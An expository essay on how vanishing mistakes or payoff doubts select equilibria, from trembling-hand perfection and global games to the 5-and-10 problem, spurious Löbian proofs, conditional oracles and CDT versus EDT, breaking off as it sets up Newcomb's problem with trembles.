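Experiments on games with a safe convention and a more rewarding one have had mixed results. According to Lim and Neary, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found in 1990 that large groups consistently settled on the inferior, risk-dominant equilibrium. But in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012), experienced participants coordinated on the more rewarding equilibrium, though it was not risk-dominant. The participants' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours risk dominance.

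People may not follow the best-reply rule. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that their participants did not simply reply to the previous round, and that simulations matched the results only when the simulated players followed the participants' actual rule. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates a repeated stag hunt between two agents who don't know the payoffs and learn instead of playing best replies. When the agents learn slowly and are prone to mistakes, they can coordinate on the outcome that is best for both.

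## Rational players with trembling hands or slightly uncertain payoffs

Mistakes select a convention in a population by moving people from one convention to another. In a game between rational players, the possibility of mistakes can select an equilibrium even if none occurs, because each player takes that possibility into account. Which equilibrium survives can depend on which mistakes the players think are more likely. Small doubts about payoffs have a similar effect.

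### A threat that is never tested

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives each firm −1.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing plans alone. In one such equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares the market. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans a price war. This plan doesn't reduce the incumbent's payoff as long as the entrant stays out, but after entry a price war would give the incumbent 2 less than sharing. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, rejects equilibria of the second kind because it is irrational to expect a rational player to act irrationally.

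Reinhard Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was to require equilibrium behaviour in every subgame, including those the players never reach. This excludes the price war, but it does not help when a player has to act without knowing exactly what happened before. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) proposed a stronger condition. Suppose that a player's hand may tremble at every decision point, independently of trembles elsewhere, so that each available action has a small positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of trembles shrinking to zero, each player's intended strategy remains a best reply to the others' trembling play.

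If the entrant enters by mistake with probability ε, planning a price war rather than sharing lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2ε. For any ε > 0, the incumbent therefore plans to share and starts a war only by mistake, with some small probability δ. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is then 1 − 2δ, which is more than 0. So only entry followed by sharing survives, whatever the relative sizes of ε and δ.

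### Beliefs as ratios of trembles

Now let the entrant choose between a large and a small plant. The incumbent sees that a firm has entered, but not which plant it has built. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are:

| | Share | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Large plant | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Small plant | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |

A price war pays for the incumbent only if the probability of a small plant is above 1/2. Suppose the entrant intends to stay out, but builds a large plant by mistake with probability ε_L and a small one with probability ε_S. After an entry, the incumbent should believe that the plant is small with probability

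ε_S / (ε_S + ε_L).

Without trembles this is 0/0. If the two mistakes are equally likely, it is 1/2 for every ε. If the small plant is three times as likely as the large one, it is 3/4, and if ε_S = ε_L², it tends to 0 as the trembles vanish. The limit can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on the choice of trembles.

The ratio of the two mistake probabilities determines the incumbent's best reply and therefore the outcome. If the entrant is more likely to build a small plant by mistake, the incumbent fights and the entrant should stay out. If a large plant is the more likely mistake, the incumbent shares and the entrant should build a large plant. Both outcomes are trembling-hand perfect because the definition requires only that some trembles support each one.

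### Which trembles should count

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson made players' beliefs an explicit part of the solution. In their sequential equilibrium, each action must be optimal given the player's belief, and the beliefs must be limits of the ratios that some vanishing trembles produce. Both outcomes of the entry game satisfy these conditions. Sequential equilibrium differs from Selten's condition only in that an action need not be optimal before the limit, which matters when there are ties. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, note that the two conditions coincide for almost all payoffs. They prove that quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for the mistakes of others but not for their own later ones, also coincides with them for almost all payoffs.

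Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts the trembles. If one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's must go to zero as the trembles vanish. Against a price war, the entrant loses 1 with a large plant and 2 with a small one. The small plant must therefore be far less likely than the large one, so the incumbent shares the market after an entry, and staying out is not a proper equilibrium.

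Myerson also showed that actions nobody would choose can affect which equilibria are perfect. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, but not a perfect one, because A is the better reply if there is any chance that the other player chooses A. Now suppose there is also an action C, and each player gets −9 if A meets C and −7 if B or C meets C. If the other player intends B but plays A or C by mistake with probability ε each, A yields −8ε and B yields −7ε, so B is the better reply and both choosing B becomes perfect. It is still not proper, because C is a much worse mistake than A and must therefore be much rarer, which makes A the better reply again.

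Properness compares a player's mistakes only with that player's other mistakes. If a third player learns that one of two others has deviated, but not which one, their belief about who did again depends on the ratio of two tremble probabilities. When each of the two had only one possible mistake, properness doesn't restrict this ratio.

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* defines perfect and proper equilibrium in terms of what a player believes, without taking a limit. A player has a ranked list of beliefs and uses the second only to break ties left by the first. The incumbent's first belief is that the entrant stays out, which makes sharing and fighting equally good, so the incumbent chooses between them using its second belief, which is about the plant.

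A more cautious response is to accept an equilibrium only if all trembles agree. An equilibrium is strictly perfect if, for every choice of small trembles, the game with those trembles has an equilibrium close to it. Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, compares this with true perfection, which is stronger still. The difficulty is that some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first:

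| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The column player always does best with Left, and the row player is indifferent when facing Left. The row player should choose Top if Middle is the more likely mistake, and Bottom if Right is. No single equilibrium is close to the solution in both cases.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens responded in 1986 by selecting sets of equilibria. A stable set is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every version of the game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In this game, the stable set consists of Top with Left and Bottom with Left. Every finite game has a stable set, but the theory may no longer recommend a single strategy to each player. In the game with two plants, a large plant followed by sharing is a stable set on its own, and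 no stable set includes staying out.

### Doubts about payoffs

Trembles remove the price war from the first entry game, but a small doubt about payoffs can bring it back. Suppose that with probability δ the entrant is an aggressive firm that always enters, and that the incumbent gets 1 from fighting such a firm and −1 from sharing with it. Suppose also that ordinary entrants stay out. The incumbent then infers that any firm that enters is aggressive, so it fights, and ordinary entrants do best to stay out. For every δ > 0, each player strictly prefers to behave this way. If ordinary entrants also enter by mistake with probability ε, the incumbent fights when δ is larger than about ε and shares when it is smaller, so the outcome again depends on the ratio of two vanishing probabilities. Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 that suitable payoff perturbations can make any equilibrium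 strict.

Other payoff perturbations don't select anything. In 1973 John Harsanyi gave every player a small private payoff shock, independent of the others' shocks. Van Damme explains that in almost every game the equilibria are regular, meaning that they move only slightly when the payoffs do, and that each is a limit of equilibria with shocks as the shocks shrink to zero. In the stag hunt, for example, if my partner almost always chooses A, a tiny shock to my payoffs won't stop me from choosing A.

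Shocks that affect both players at once are more powerful. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied players who each observe the payoffs with a small error. In their example, as Morris and Shin (2000) present it in *Global Games*, two players decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both know θ, each does better to invest when θ is above 1 and not to invest when θ is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

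Now let each player i see only a signal x_i = θ + σe_i, where the errors e_i are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Before the players see their signals, all values of θ are equally likely. A player with signal x therefore has an expected value of x for θ, and believes the other player's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ√2.

Nobody invests with a signal below 0. A player whose signal is just above 0 thinks the other's signal is below 0 with probability of almost 1/2, so investing would lose money on average. In general, if nobody invests below some cutoff k, the expected payoff from investing is at most

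x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Nobody therefore invests below the x at which this expression is zero, which gives a new and higher cutoff. For σ = 0.1, the successive cutoffs are 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 and so on. The same argument from above shows that everyone invests above 1, then above 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64. Both sequences converge to the only k that reproduces itself, which is k = Φ(0) = 1/2.

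The cutoff is 1/2 for every σ > 0. If θ = 0.4 and σ is tiny, both players are almost certain that they would each earn 0.4 by investing together, yet neither invests. The argument for this starts from signals below 0, which both players consider very unlikely.

### Why the error distribution drops out

The result holds for any two-player, two-action game of this kind, even with unequal payoffs. Oyama's *Global Games* (2024) gives a short proof. Let p₁ be the probability of player 2 investing that makes player 1 indifferent, and define p₂ likewise for player 2. Both fall as θ rises. Suppose player 1 invests above a cutoff c₁ and player 2 above a cutoff c₂.

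When all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, a player's belief about the difference x₂ − x₁ is the same for every signal. At the cutoff c₁, player 1 thinks that player 2 invests with probability P(x₂ − x₁ ≥ c₂ − c₁). At c₂, player 2 thinks that player 1 invests with probability P(x₂ − x₁ ≤ c₂ − c₁). These probabilities add up to 1 for any distribution of the errors. Since both players are indifferent at their cutoffs, p₁ + p₂ = 1 there. As the errors vanish, the cutoffs merge, so the players invest if p₁ + p₂ is below 1 and don't invest if it is above 1.

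This is the general form of risk dominance. In the stag hunt, each player chooses A only if the other is at least 3/4 likely to choose it. The two thresholds add up to 3/2, which is more than 1, so vanishing errors select B, as uniform mistakes do. If one investor needs a probability of 0.2 that the other will invest, and the second needs 0.7, the sum is 0.9 and both invest, although the second would refuse at even odds.

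Any continuous, positive prior distribution of θ gives the same limit, because the prior is almost flat over the narrow range of values consistent with a precise signal. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that payoffs at other values of θ don't affect which equilibrium is selected either, as long as each extreme action is dominant at some value of θ.

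### Games in which the errors decide

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theory to any number of players and actions. They assume that each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do, and when θ is higher. The limit is then unique for any given error distribution, but different distributions may give different limits.

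A game with three investors, two small firms and a fund, shows how this happens. A firm that invests gains 0.6 if the fund also invests and loses 0.4 if the fund doesn't. If the fund invests, it gains 0.5 when both firms invest and loses 0.5 otherwise. Either everyone invests or nobody does. To turn this into a global game, we add θ to every payoff from investing and look at what happens near θ = 0.

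Let s be the probability that a firm at its cutoff assigns to the fund investing. By the two-player argument, the fund at its own cutoff assigns probability 1 − s to each firm investing. The firms need s to be above 0.4.

- If the firms' signals are much more accurate than the fund's, the firms see almost the same thing. The fund expects them to invest together with probability 1 − s, and it needs this to be above 0.5. A value such as s = 0.45 satisfies everyone, so the limit is that all three invest.
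- If the fund's signal is much more accurate, the firms' errors are independent from its point of view. It expects both to invest with probability (1 − s)², which is at most 0.36. This is too low, so the limit is that nobody invests.

The errors vanish in both cases, and only their relative sizes differ. Morris and Shin describe the same effect in a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones. They also give a condition under which the selected equilibrium doesn't depend on the errors. Suppose each player i is willing to play their part in an equilibrium whenever they believe there is at least a probability p_i that the others will play theirs. If the p_i add up to less than 1, every error distribution selects that equilibrium. For the three investors, the sums are 1.3 for investing and 1.7 for not investing, so neither equilibrium meets the condition.

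Basteck and colleagues list the sizes of game for which the errors never matter:

| Players | Always noise-independent | Counterexamples exist |
|---|---|---|
| Two, same payoffs | Up to 3 actions each | 4 actions each |
| Three or more, same payoffs | 2 actions each | 3 actions each |
| Two, different payoffs | 2 actions for one player, any number for the other | 3 actions each |
| Three or more, different payoffs | None | 2 actions each |

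As in Myerson's example, an option that nobody uses can change the selection. Basteck and colleagues describe three lenders who can each keep their money, for a payoff of 1, or make an unsecured loan to a firm. The loan pays 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if one does and 2 if both do. In symmetric games with two actions, vanishing errors select the action that pays most on average if these cases are equally likely. The loan's average is 8/9, so nobody lends. Suppose the lenders can also offer secured loans, which pay less than unsecured ones if the project succeeds and more if it fails. With the paper's numbers, secured loans beat keeping the money by 10/9 to 1, and unsecured loans beat secured ones by 14/9 to 13/9, so all three lenders make unsecured loans.

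### Beliefs about beliefs

Even with two players and two actions, a richer class of perturbations can reverse the selection. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, discuss an example by Morris and Shin in which the two investors also see a public signal y. Its variance is about 0.4σ, so for small σ it is much less accurate than the private signals. As σ goes to 0, the cutoff c for investing satisfies

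c = Φ(√π (c − y)).

The cutoff is about 0.95 for y = 0 and about 0.05 for y = 1, so at θ = 0.4 the players invest if y = 1 but not if y = 0. The public signal changes a player's estimate of θ only by an amount of order σ. But the two private signals also differ by about σ, so this change is enough to affect the odds that the other player's signal is above the cutoff. Such a misleading public signal is very unlikely, however. At σ = 0.001, observing y = 1 when θ = 0.4 would require an error of about 30 standard deviations. When y is close to θ, as it nearly always is, the players still choose the risk-dominant action.

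Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 changes the players' beliefs in another way. Suppose θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability 1/2.

If θ = −0.4, player 1 doesn't invest. A player 2 who receives nothing thinks there is a 2/3 probability that θ = −0.4, and doesn't invest either. A player 1 who gets no reply thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the first message was lost, in which case player 2 isn't investing. The expected payoff from investing is then at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so nobody ever invests.

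If the other possible value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, investing is always best at that value. Each step of the argument then favours investing, because a player who gets no reply expects at least 0.4 − 1/3 from it, which is positive, so both players always invest. After a thousand messages, the players in either version know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for about a thousand levels. They still act differently in the two versions because the versions differ in a value of θ that both players ruled out early in the exchange.

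Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this happens in general. An action is rationalizable if it survives when we repeatedly delete every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the remaining ones. In the investment game, both actions are rationalizable when θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has finitely many possible beliefs and every action is strictly best for some possible payoffs. Then, for any rationalizable action and any k, some beliefs almost agree with the original ones up to level k but make that action the only rationalizable one. The proof builds these beliefs in layers, starting with players who are certain of payoffs that make some action dominant. It then adds players whose beliefs about the first group make the desired action their only best reply, and repeats this step for each higher layer.

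The answer also stays the same under further small changes in beliefs, so almost any perturbation leads to a definite prediction, but which prediction depends on the perturbation. Therefore, no refinement, including those based on trembles, can make a prediction that is robust to all such changes unless the prediction already holds for every rationalizable action. Bergin and Lipman's theorem has the same form, with mistake rates in place of beliefs. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that for repeated games, suitable beliefs can single out any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) works out which strategies perturbed beliefs can select when players move in sequence and may know something about the payoffs.

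How serious this is depends on which beliefs count as close. In both e-mail games, the prior probability that θ = 0.4 is only 1/2. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris instead required the original payoffs to have a prior probability close to 1. Such perturbations can still make not investing the only outcome at θ = 0.4, but they can't make investing the only outcome. The e-mail game suggests why. When the other value of θ is rare, the argument can spread only if messages seldom get lost. A player who gets no reply then thinks the message and the reply are about equally likely to have been lost. Those odds are enough to stop a player from investing at θ = 0.4 but not to make one invest.

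The theorem also assumes that players can reason through any number of levels. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) allows for the possibility that they can't. For a class of models, every strict equilibrium is then robust, so small changes in beliefs no longer select one of them.

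## The value of an action a deterministic agent never takes

Rational players can use small chances of error to decide how to respond to a move that nobody intends to make. An agent that can predict its own choices has a similar problem even when it is alone. It has to compare its possible actions, including the ones it knows it won't take.

### Five dollars or ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, a computer program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as it can. It has access to its own source code, which is deterministic, so with enough time it could work out which bill it will take.

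Suppose the program follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. If the program is certain to take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, so the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is 0/0 and could be any number c.

If c is below 5, the program takes the $5, so its certainty that it would do so is correct. It could just as consistently be certain of taking the $10, if it assigned any value below 10 to taking the $5. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an informal version of the error, in which a program that knows it maximizes money supposes that it takes the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and takes the $5.

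People can also have absurd beliefs about an option they reject. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives the example of someone who thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief does no harm if the person takes the $10. A program that takes the $5 because of an equally absurd belief about the $10 loses money, and it never observes the outcome that would correct the belief.

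### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant show that the same thing can happen to a program that uses logic instead of probabilities. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

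1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the $5.
3. Both halves of S are then true, the first because the program gets $5 and the second because it doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this too, since it knows its own code.

By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is a spurious conditional, true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Searching for longer doesn't help, because a long search guarantees that the program finds the proof.

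The program could instead choose the better action according to the first proofs it finds. In a simple world the correct proofs are short, so it takes the $10. But spurious proofs don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the program may find one of them first.

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives a remedy he developed with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies instead of single actions.) If the program finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose its formal system could prove that taking the $10 yields $0. The system can also prove, from the code of the world, that taking the $10 yields $10, so it could prove that the program doesn't take the $10. But given that proof, the program would take the $10, and the system would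 have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove that taking the $10 yields $0, and the program never has to apply the rule.

This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies programs that have such an oracle but not the rule. For each action, each program goes through the possible payoffs in a known order and records the first one for which a proof exists. If the program checks $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it takes the $5, by Löb's theorem.

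If the program checks the highest conceivable payoff first for every action, it always makes the best choice. If it proved that it would not take some action, that action would look as good as possible, so the program would take it or another action it had proved it would not take. Either choice would contradict a proof, which protects the program just as Slepnev's rule does. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best choice in every world of his model, but he finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

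### Letting the agent tremble

In the probabilistic version, a small chance of error solves the problem. If the program takes the $10 by mistake with probability ε, the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is

10ε/ε = 10

for every ε > 0. The limit is therefore 10, however small the tremble is and however it shrinks. It is noise-independent over all trembles that are unrelated to anything else that affects the payoff.

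The answer can change if a tremble carries information about the world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and turns right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Turning right would be a sign of damage, and the agent might avoid it for that reason alone. Suppose our program takes the $10 only when it is damaged, and the damage costs $8. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is then $2, no matter how rare damage is, so it prefers the $5.

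If harmless slips have probability ε and damage has probability δ, the value of taking the $10 is

(10ε + 2δ)/(ε + δ).

This is above 5 only if δ is less than 5ε/3. As both probabilities vanish, the limit can be any number from 2 to 10, depending on their ratio. The incumbent firm's belief about an unexpected entrant also depends on a ratio of two vanishing probabilities.

Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough. One approach is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action at random now and then and learns from the results. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate case, irrelevant to its normal choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure which action it will take. This resembles Slepnev's rule but uses probabilities.

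In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) put the tremble only in the agent's beliefs. The agent's policy is deterministic, but its model of the world must give every action a positive probability. They accept that the model then doesn't match reality. The model must also specify how each improbable action relates to the hidden state of the world, so the $10 can still be a sign of damage under the model.

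In an online discussion of a post by Paul Christiano on causality and EDT, a commenter suggested adding random noise to the agent's actions and letting the noise's standard deviation go to zero. The commenter saw no serious problem unless the answer depended on the procedure, and thought this unlikely. Jessica Taylor replied with a link to her own construction, which takes a limit of this kind. The answer does not depend on the procedure when slips are harmless, but the damage example shows that it can in other cases. Similarly, the convention that vanishing mistakes select depends on how the mistake rates vary.

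### An oracle for conditional questions

Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an EDT agent that has accurate beliefs about itself and still takes the $10. The construction uses a finite set of programs that can flip coins and return either 0 or 1. The programs can also consult a conditional oracle, which is a table of answers to questions about four programs m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂. Each question is whether m₁ is more likely to return 1 given that n₁ returns 1 than m₂ is given that n₂ returns 1.

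The programs' behaviour depends on the table, so the correct answers do too. Taylor therefore draws the table at random from a distribution Q and looks for a Q that gives correct answers to questions about itself.

1. Q *weakly leads to* Q′ if the tables in Q′ give correct answers about programs that use tables from Q. To avoid dividing by zero, compare P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) · P(n₂ = 1) with P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) · P(n₁ = 1). If the first product is larger, the answer must be 1. If it is smaller, the answer must be 0. If the two are equal, any answer is allowed.
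2. If n₁ never returns 1, both products are zero, so any answer is allowed. The condition in step 1 therefore permits an agent that always takes the $5.
3. To exclude this, keep only the pairs (Q, Q′) in which Q is *fully mixed*, meaning that it gives every possible table a positive probability. Then add the limits of all sequences of such pairs. This is the closure of the relation.
4. For each Q, also add all mixtures of the distributions Q′ now paired with it. Q *leads to* all of these.
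5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now guarantees that some Q leads to itself. The theorem requires that the relation contain its limits and that each Q lead to a nonempty set that contains all its own mixtures. Taylor calls such a Q reflective.

In Taylor's version of the 5-and-10 problem, taking the $10 counts as a win and taking the $5 counts as a loss. The agent asks the oracle whether a win is more likely given that the agent takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5, and takes the $10 if the answer is 1.

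Let q be the probability that the answer is 1, which is also the probability that the agent takes the $10. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, both conditional probabilities exist. The agent wins with probability 1 if it takes the $10 and with probability 0 if it takes the $5, so 1 is the only correct answer for every such q.

At q = 0, the weak relation allows any new value, including 0, so always taking the $5 is consistent. The closure allows only limits of pairs (q, 1), so 0 leads only to 1. Its only fixed point is q = 1, where the agent always takes the $10.

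The final agent doesn't tremble. The fully mixed distributions only determine how the oracle must answer questions about events of probability zero, much as trembles determine beliefs in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Taylor also makes this comparison. Every sequence of fully mixed distributions gives the same answer here because the payoff depends only on the action.

The construction doesn't help if the condition has positive probability but is misleading. Suppose damage makes the agent take the $10 with a small, fixed probability. An agent that always takes the $5 when undamaged then has a well-defined value for the $10, which is $2. The oracle can correctly report that the $5 is better, so taking the $5 is again a fixed point.

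### Other ways to fill in 0/0

Another approach is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent then has a probability for A given B even when B has probability zero. If B entails A, this probability is 1. An agent that regards taking the $10 as possible, and as entailing a payoff of $10, therefore values that action correctly. A commenter on Taylor's essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that an agent similar to EDT can escape the 5-and-10 problem this way.

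The difficulty returns if the agent knows its code so well that "I take the $10" contradicts what it knows. Anything then follows from assuming that it takes the $10, including a payoff of $0. Even without a contradiction, the laws of probability don't determine whether taking the $10 would indicate a slip or damage.

An agent could also use a ranked list of beliefs (lexicographic probabilities), like the incumbent in the entry game. To evaluate the $10, it uses the first belief on the list that gives taking the $10 a positive probability. Alternatively, it could give this action an infinitesimal probability ε, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number and obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. Then 10ε/ε is exactly 10, so the agent doesn't need to take a limit.

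Both methods still need information about the tremble. The lower-ranked belief has to specify how likely damage is if the agent takes the $10. With infinitesimals, (10ε + 2δ)/(ε + δ) still depends on the ratio of ε to δ. Infinitesimals can also weaken Slepnev's rule. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, having an agent immediately take any action with probability 0 may guarantee each action only an infinitesimal probability.

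When the possibilities are continuous, probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero can have several limits, even if the original distribution never changes. Suppose you pick a point uniformly at random on a globe and learn that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, which runs from pole to pole. How likely is the point to be within 30 degrees of the equator? The meridian has zero area, so we have to approximate it by a thin region.

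- The region between two nearby lines of longitude is widest at the equator and narrows towards the poles. As it shrinks to the meridian, the probability tends to sin 30°, or 1/2.
- A strip of constant width around the meridian gives equal weight to equal lengths. The probability tends to 60/180, or 1/3.

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Andrey Kolmogorov concluded in 1933 that a probability conditional on a single event of probability zero has no meaning by itself. We also have to specify the family of events that the event belongs to, such as the lines of longitude.

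When an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel, each exact angle has probability zero even if the agent trembles over the whole range. The agent therefore still has to define the value of an angle as a limit over nearby cases.

### Changing the past or breaking a law

Causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, avoids the 0/0 by not conditioning on the action. As Everitt and colleagues explain, EDT weights each hidden state of the world by its probability given the action, whereas CDT uses the state's unconditional probability. In the damage example, CDT values the $10 at 10 − 8δ and the $5 at 5 − 8δ, so it recommends the $10 even if only damaged programs ever take it.

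CDT needs a causal model that specifies what would happen after each action, including actions the agent never takes. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together rule out every action except the actual one, so imagining a different action means changing either the past or the laws. A common version of CDT keeps the past and allows a "small miracle" just before the action, such as a neuron firing in violation of the laws.

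Arif Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that this leads to bad advice. Suzie believes in determinism and must either raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world in the distant past and the actual laws determine that she lowers it. Her payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | +$1 | −$10 |

If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. But P concerns the distant past, which a small miracle leaves unchanged, so CDT uses the same probability p for both actions. The expected value is 11p − 1 for raising her hand and 11p − 10 for lowering it. Raising is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends raising her hand, which is certain to lose her $1.

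Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a better account of what "would" happen can't remove the conflict completely. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. Let H be the proposition that D and the state of the world in 1900 together entail that you raise your hand. Consider two choices:

- You care only about the truth. Raising your hand endorses D, and not raising it denies D.
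- You receive a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if you don't raise your hand.

Causal decision theorists want to raise their hand in the first case, because D is probably true. In the second, they want to take the bonus, because they can't influence what happened in 1900.

Suppose we value each action by its expected utility under some probability distribution that we get by supposing the action, no matter how. If you raise your hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that only H is. If you don't, let d be the probability that only H is true, and f the probability that neither is. D cannot be true without H if you raise your hand, or together with H if you don't. Raising your hand is therefore the better choice in the first case only if a > d + f. Taking the bonus in the second case, however small it is, requires a + b ≤ d. Together these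 imply

a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a,

which is impossible.

EDT gives up the second choice. Elga describes several other responses, including the proposal in Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) to exclude combinations of actions and causal hypotheses that contradict the laws of nature. Another response is to deny that these cases are genuine decisions. Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. Wolfgang Schwarz notes that a version of CDT based on this view recommends the bet that Ahmed favours.

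*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) defends CDT by rejecting Elga's assumption that you start from the same beliefs in both cases. As you deliberate, you become more confident that you will take one action, and therefore more confident that the past determined it. Your beliefs at the moment of choice can then differ between the two cases, so Elga's inequalities no longer have to hold at the same time.

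Part of this dispute is about which perturbation to use. A small miracle changes the laws slightly and makes P independent of Suzie's action. A small change in the past keeps the laws and makes P true exactly when she lowers her hand. Shrinking either change doesn't bring the two answers closer. In the 5-and-10 problem, both changes normally lead to choosing the $10, because neither affects how much the bills are worth.

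### Changing the code

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor suggests imagining that the agent has different source code instead. If the agent's code, A, takes the $5, then imagining that A takes the $10 is contradictory, but we can imagine that the agent has different code, B, which takes the $10. A proof that A takes the $5 doesn't apply to B, so the spurious conditional doesn't arise and Slepnev's rule is unnecessary. Imagining B also means imagining a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

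A commenter objects that a world in which the agent has different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has learned from many trials that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The most plausible world in which its code makes it go right despite this experience might be one in which going right usually pays $100. An agent that used that world to value going right would go right in the real world and get $5. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a program that always maximizes its payoff choosing the worse option, but agrees that the theory is not yet well worked out. Different code, like the cosmic ray, can be evidence about the world, so the value of the unchosen action depends on which alternative code the agent considers.

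## Predictors and copies: when the choice of noise decides the action

In the 5-and-10 problem, every harmless tremble leads to the same value for the $10. But when a predictor anticipates the agent's choice or a copy runs the same program, the agent's action can be evidence about what the predictor or copy does. The limit for vanishing trembles then depends on whether the predictor can foresee a tremble and whether the copy shares it.

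### Newcomb's problem with trembles

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both, because the choice can't change the contents and the transparent box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the opaque box if the choice is strong enough evidence about the prediction.

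If an agent is certain to take both boxes, its expected payoff given that it takes only one is again 0/0. To avoid this, suppose it trembles, taking the option it doesn't intend with probability ε. Suppose also that the predictor always knows what the agent intends and foresees each tremble with probability q.

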